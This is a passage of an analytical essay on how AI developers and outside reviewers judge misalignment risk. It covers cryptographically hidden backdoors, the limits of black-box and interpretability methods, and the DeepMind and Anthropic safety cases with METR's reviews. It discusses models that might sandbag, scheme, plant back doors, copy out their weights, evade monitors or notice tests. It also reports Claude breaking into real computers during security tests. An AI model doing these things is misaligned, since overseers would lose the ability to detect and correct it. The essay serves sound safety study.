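The weights may also come from someone who wants to deceive the investigator. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir imagined a bank that pays a contractor to train a network for deciding loan applications. A dishonest contractor keeps a secret key that can be used to change any application slightly and get the opposite decision.

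They proved that, for certain simple kinds of network and under a standard assumption from cryptography, the bank can't detect this even with all the weights and the training data. For every test that runs in a practical amount of time,

|Pr(alarm | tampered network) − Pr(alarm | honest network)| is negligible.

"Negligible" here means that as the contractor makes the secret key longer, the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key's length. The bank therefore does not do noticeably better than guessing. The network can even seem resistant to small changes in its inputs when every input has a small change that flips the answer.

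A companion theorem shows that, for any classifier, a tester who can only query the network cannot find a single input on which the tampered and untampered versions disagree. The guarantee against white-box investigators is narrower, covering a family of shallow networks but no language models.

Both theorems concern deliberate tampering, not accidental flaws. The contractor chose the tampering so that finding it would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Ordinary training involves no secret key and isn't designed to hide flaws. A flaw that a model picks up from its training data may leave obvious traces, as narrow fine-tuning does. It may also be too complex for anyone to recognise with present methods, but the theorems give no reason to expect that.

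A company that uses someone else's model needs to know who trained it and how, even if it can inspect the weights. If AI agents did most of the work of training their successors, it would be harder to distinguish planted flaws from accidental ones, because an agent with bad aims could then be in a position similar to the contractor's.

### Can either method give high confidence?

Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team behind the autoencoder results, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive AI can write whatever people want to read but would find it much harder to fake its internal computations. In 2025 he argued that black-box methods fall short of that standard of reliability, but so does interpretability. He doubts that current research will make either approach highly reliable for superintelligent systems,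 which he suggests could mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe.

One of his reasons is that researchers have no independent record of what a network is doing, so they must judge their explanations by imperfect substitutes. Another is that networks seem to combine clean, understandable structure with a great many messy special rules. He guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but he can't be sure. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it isn't.

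Nanda therefore recommends combining several imperfect checks. He had proposed using steering to make a model think it wasn't being tested, months before Anthropic published such an experiment. He also thinks black-box methods have unused potential. Testers could ask many copies of a model the same questions without letting the copies coordinate their answers, or edit a model's chain of thought so that it appears to have concluded that it isn't being tested.

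Layers help most when they fail on different cases. If two methods each miss a share *m* of dangerous cases, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss a share

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

Suppose two methods each miss 10 per cent of the cases they should catch. If their failures are unrelated, together they miss 1 per cent, but with a correlation of 0.5 they miss 5.5 per cent. Three unrelated methods of this quality would reach Nanda's 99.9 per cent. A probe trained on labels from a monitor that reads transcripts will probably miss some of the same cases as that monitor, because its labels include the monitor's mistakes. Developers who want independent layers should get their labels from different places, even if that makes each layer more expensive.

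A commenter on Nanda's argument thought that he had treated black-box testing and interpretability as more equal than they are. Black-box tests are limited in principle because they can't distinguish two models that give the same answers, which is the limit in Santos-Grueiro's theorem. The obstacles to interpretability might be only practical, although the commenter took no firm view on that.

This asymmetry is real for accidental flaws. Two networks of the same design that behave differently on some untested input must have different weights, so an investigator could in principle find the difference. Goldwasser and colleagues show that someone can hide such a difference so that it can't be found in practice. Even for accidental flaws, a difference that would take a century to find is of no use to a company that plans to release its model next month. These objections don't undermine the commenter's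 practical suggestion that developers should state which dangers each method could not detect even if it worked as intended.

Hubinger puts more weight on interpretability. Replying to Soares, he wrote that it is probably the only plausible way to become highly confident that a training process is safe. His main reason is that it can reveal problems during training, so developers don't have to get everything right in advance. They have to be careful how they use that information, because training a model against a probe can teach it to avoid the probe.

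His view and Nanda's can both be true. Interpretability may be the only possible source of high confidence even if no current method provides it. Judging by these statements, they disagree about how much to expect from better methods, though Nanda makes a large exception. He says he cannot predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve before superintelligence arrives, such as by inspecting every feature in a sparse autoencoder. These researchers could remove the shortage of expert time, but they would still need some way to check their explanations, and the labels, planted flaws and interventions available today all depend at some point on the model's behavior.

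## What evidence do published safety cases rest on, and what can outside reviewers see?

Developers deciding whether to use a model have to combine all these kinds of evidence into one argument. Two such arguments are public and have had outside reviews. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In August 2026 Anthropic argued that misalignment in its models, meaning unintended aims or conduct, posed little risk of catastrophe. Both companies relied heavily on what their models could not do, and the evidence for this came mostly from black-box tests.

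### DeepMind's argument from inability

Nobody knows how to prove that a model has no hidden aims. Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind avoided the problem by arguing that Gemini couldn't have carried out such aims even if it had them. Their argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and how people use and oversee it.
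2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two.

The second step has a backup, because lacking either ability is enough. If each set of tests had a 10 per cent chance of missing the ability it tested for, and those errors were unrelated, both sets would fail only 1 per cent of the time. The first step has no such backup, so if it had a 10 per cent chance of being false, the whole argument would have about an 11 per cent chance of failing, and better tests could reduce that only to 10 per cent.

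DeepMind supported the second step with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The awareness tests covered behaviour such as working out what constraints apply and lifting them. All sixteen are black-box tests, and the safety case contains no white-box evidence.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) is a detailed critique of a published safety case. Six people each worked on it for about a day a week over three months. At an illustrative $100 an hour, their time would cost roughly $62,000 for one round of comments. For each piece of evidence, the reviewers asked whether it would be more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false.

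| Evidence | Kind | Reviewers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth tests | Black-box | Moderate support for a lack of top human-level stealth on these tasks; weak support for a lack of it in real use |
| Situational-awareness tests | Black-box | Moderate support for the model not reliably showing the tested behaviours; weak support for a lack of awareness in real use |
| Papers cited to show that severe harm requires awareness | Outside-the-box | Support only the weaker claim that awareness matters for safety |
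| Comparison with employees under ordinary oversight | Outside-the-box | An intuitive analogy with little evidence behind it |

The last two rows fit the label "outside-the-box" only loosely, because they concern AI systems and employees in general rather than Gemini specifically.

The first step depends on the comparison with employees. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to sabotage it. The reviewers looked for cases where people had done severe harm without stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market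 in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied a definition that included losses above $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss was smaller than that, so the CrowdStrike outage is the better example. The outage was an accident, but it weakens the first step. If one careless change can get past ordinary controls and do billions of dollars of harm, a model that made such a change on purpose might need to hide very little.

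### Three counter-cases

The reviewers then built three arguments against relying on the case, which they call counter-cases.

DeepMind had not shown that Gemini was trying to succeed on the tests, and failing them would not show inability if the model was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The awareness tests covered a narrow range of behaviour, and the stealth tests were less independent of one another than a reader might assume from their number. It was also unclear whether the tested system had the tools and accumulated context that the model would have in actual use.

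The second concerns human oversight, and DeepMind did not describe in detail how it works. AI systems act faster and at a larger scale than employees, and many copies may make the same mistake at once. Their overseers may get tired or start to trust them too much. DeepMind said the case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

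The third is that DeepMind assessed only the product. Makers of aircraft and medical devices also have to show that their organisation and its procedures are sound.

The first counter-case includes a more general objection, that black-box tests "cannot on their own provide the level of assurance" that a high-stakes decision requires. The reviewers cite Bloomfield and Rushby for this, and Bloomfield is one of the reviewers, so it is not an independent finding. But the arithmetic also suggests that the sixteen tests are a poor basis for ruling out a catastrophe. Even if a model failed all of them, and they were a random sample of the situations that matter, the model could still succeed in up to 17 per cent of those situations, at 95 per cent confidence.

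Examining Gemini's internals would have answered only part of this criticism. The reviewers could have tested for sandbagging by briefly training the model on correct examples, which requires access to the weights or a service that trains the model on request. But most of the information they lacked was outside-the-box. To assess the second and third counter-cases, they needed to know who uses the model, who checks its work, and how DeepMind runs its safety process.

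They also held the case to a standard that DeepMind may not have intended it to meet. They could not establish whether it played any part in the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only exploratory research, and they praised DeepMind for publishing it. They contacted the company briefly before they began and again when they had a draft.

An argument like this also goes out of date. It relies on the model lacking situational awareness, but Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that this ability makes a model more useful, so developers are working to increase it. Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning has since included a remark that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Noticing this isn't one of DeepMind's eleven tests, but it makes the awareness half of the argument much harder to repeat for a current model.

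### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) is broader in scope. It covers the models the company had on 15 July 2026, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall. Its misalignment section considers eight routes to catastrophe, including a model sabotaging safety research, leaving back doors in code for a later model to use, or copying its own weights to outside computers.

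Anthropic sorts misalignment into the kind it has already seen, unknown misalignment that would affect a model's behaviour almost everywhere, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in certain contexts. In outline, the risk from each kind is

chance that it is present × harm if nothing stops it × chance that nothing stops it.

Eight numbered claims are meant to show that enough of these terms are small. The table groups the main claims by the kind of evidence they need.

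| Claim | Main evidence | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Tests of what models can do unnoticed | Mostly black-box |
| Known misalignment would do little harm | Records of past misbehaviour | Outputs, held by Anthropic |
| Unknown misalignment that affects nearly all behaviour is very unlikely | Earlier models; models trained to be misaligned; details of training | Outside-the-box |
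| | Alignment assessment | Black-box and white-box |
| Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe | Monitoring of internal use; sandboxes; code review | Outputs and outside-the-box |
| Deliberate tampering poses little risk | Security measures; likely motives | Outside-the-box |

A covert capability is an ability to get around the checks that Anthropic uses to assess and control its models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an earlier document about Mythos Preview, broke covert capabilities down into abilities such as reasoning without writing anything down, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively.

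The first claim supports several of the others. Anthropic has not seen severe misalignment in its earlier models, in its assessments or in its monitoring records, and it treats this as evidence that there is little severe misalignment to find. That inference holds only if the models couldn't have hidden the misalignment.

A made-up example shows why this is a weak point. Suppose a dangerous misalignment has a 10 per cent chance of being present and safeguards have a 10 per cent chance of missing it. Multiplying the two gives 1 per cent. Now allow a 10 per cent chance that the models do have strong covert capabilities, and suppose that both figures would then be 50 per cent. The total becomes

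0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 25% = 3.4%.

Nearly three-quarters of the remaining risk comes from doubt about the first claim. One mistake would weaken the factors together, even though they look like separate layers of protection.

Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations. It also acknowledges that dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that misalignment limited to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

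### Why METR agreed, and why it wasn't satisfied

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the alignment training or the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

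These judgements are consistent. To cause a catastrophe, a misaligned model would have to carry out a long and difficult plan without being stopped, and a model that can't do this is fairly safe whatever its aims. An assessor can accept that argument and still think that nobody has shown much about the model's aims. DeepMind makes the same kind of argument, and both will weaken as models improve.

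The evidence that models have limited ability also has gaps. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish what the model could not do. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously tried had failed, and the tests did not let METR set an upper limit on its abilities. METR did see Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success in open-ended research. METR, an experienced evaluator, reasonably concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgement falls far short of a failure bound.

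The October review also checked Anthropic's reasoning more than its facts. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the published one, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader with only the public report would have been too optimistic about one of the main safeguards, and could not have corrected the mistake by testing the model through an API, the ordinary interface for querying it.

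METR (2026) had already raised evaluation awareness in its March review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the report was that the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the alignment assessment.

### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, and an auditor who can only send queries can't test the product's components separately. If a filter blocks a dangerous request, the test doesn't show what the model behind the filter would have written, which matters if somebody later finds a way past the filter. When a test reveals a fault, the outputs give little help in finding the cause.

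Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to be able to fine-tune models and study their internals. They also wanted every audit to state what access the auditors had, because a finding of no problems means little unless readers know this.

Later experiments support some parts of this argument better than others. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, training on a single example restored the hidden abilities of both sandbagging models after ordinary prompting had failed. The evidence is weaker for tools that interpret activations, which on average barely helped the agents on AuditBench. An auditor who can negotiate for only one kind of white-box access should probably ask to fine-tune the model.

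### What access costs the developer

The weights are the most valuable thing an AI company owns. A thief who copied them could run the model without paying and train away its safeguards, and the company could never get the copy back. Every outside organisation with a copy is another place to steal from, and attackers do target evaluators. METR's *Updates* record two security incidents at METR in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models. In the second, someone systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

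Auditors can do most white-box work without a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues suggested letting auditors run experiments on the company's computers through an interface, or having them work on the company's premises under legal duties like those of financial auditors. This reduces the risk of theft, but the company needs staff to build the interface and supervise its use.

Documents can't be protected so easily, because an auditor has to read them to use them. A description of how a company trains its models could help a competitor whether or not any weights leak. The company can make the auditors promise secrecy, but then the public has to take the auditors' word for what they found.

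Expert time may be the tightest constraint on outside review. METR published its October review 97 days after the date to which Anthropic's report applied. By then, METR had published evaluations of two newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The team that reviewed DeepMind's case needed three months for a first response, and a proper exchange with the developer would have taken longer. Money alone won't quickly relieve the shortage of expert time, though METR has secured commitments of about $71 million within six months.

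### What outside evaluators have received

METR's access to Anthropic is the best-documented example of how outside access has changed. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions and let METR question its staff. One of METR's questions helped Anthropic notice an internal miscommunication about training methods that might make its models' reasoning harder to monitor. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received both test access and company data, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary.

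| Published | Subject | What METR received |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report; written answers; staff interviews |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5, before release | API access; a little extra information |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1, before release | API access with visible reasoning for 10 business days; scores on 212 benchmarks; a questionnaire; one interview |
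| October 2026 | August report, misalignment section | The internal report only |
| November 2026 | August report, research section | The private report and extensive non-public data |

Nearly everything in the right-hand column is black-box or outside-the-box. The deeper access in November was to more company information, such as data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

That information changed the conclusion. Anthropic's public report had put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, though still large. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that a speed-up above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low,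 but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public can't check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions on risk freely but removed most of the evidence behind them. The company said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which helps readers judge how much they are taking on trust. For the October review itself, Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether, but it redacted nothing.

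Other companies have also given outside reviewers access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR also sent an employee to spend three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, and in October it did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. They are good evidence about safeguards because the attackers tried to defeat the actual systems rather than relying on a description of them.

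Preparing records for an outside reviewer can uncover problems. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computers during security tests, and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. All four incidents were clearly visible in the models' outputs, so finding them didn't require interpreting activations, but an outside tester couldn't have found them because only Anthropic had the records.

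### Is an invited auditor independent?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

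Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervision because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to its supervisor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

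The criticism of METR's authority is sound, because METR can't insist on seeing something or stop a release. But it can still be a meaningful check, since it has publicly called a central part of Anthropic's report inadequate and disputed how Anthropic presented its research speed.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies' claims about risk is premature, because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute. An auditor working inside Anthropic could establish whether the company ran a certain test, but would have to use judgement to decide whether "somewhat unlikely" is the right description of a hidden misalignment. More access would inform that judgement but not remove the need for it.

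### What Europe asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives outside evaluation a more formal role. The Code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta declined.

For the most capable models, signatories agree to assess the serious risks themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators assess them too. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and can't find anyone qualified. They also send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable, which gives the regulator information that the public may never see.

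Signatories agree that, after releasing a model, they will give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable versions, its chain of thought, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Access to versions with fewer safeguards partly addresses Casper and colleagues' complaint about filters. But the commitment guarantees only generous black-box access, because a developer can provide all of this through an API without showing anybody the weights or activations.

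### Should deployment depend on opening the box?

Two position papers from 2026 start from the gap between what tests can show and what regulators want to know. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* states its thesis in its title. DeepMind's safety case illustrates this gap, because it claimed that a dangerous ability was absent based on behaviour on sixteen sets of tasks. Anthropic's third claim, that its models have no severe hidden misalignment, is even further beyond what outputs alone could establish.

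If tests can't support a claim, a regulator can demand another kind of evidence or accept a narrower claim. *The Open Box Fallacy* favours the narrower claim and argues that permission to deploy a model should depend on verifying a specific use. A hospital would then have to show that a system recommends treatment safely for the hospital's own patients, under the hospital's own checks, but would not have to explain how the network works. Regulators have long licensed drugs and doctors on much the same basis.

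Under both positions, a good score on a set of general tests does not prove that a model is safe for every use. The positions are also more compatible than their titles suggest, because a claim about one use is often modest enough for behavioural evidence to support. Similarly, the reviewers of DeepMind's case wanted to know which teams would use Gemini, for what, and under whose supervision.

A use that a licence lists as a single entry may cover many kinds of work. "Research assistant at an AI company", for example, can include writing training code, running experiments and checking other models for safety. An assessor could verify a model for extracting data from papers by checking a few hundred of the values it extracts. To approve the research assistant, the assessor would need to be confident that it doesn't quietly weaken the safety work when it expects nobody to notice, and no sample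 of its ordinary work could show that by itself.
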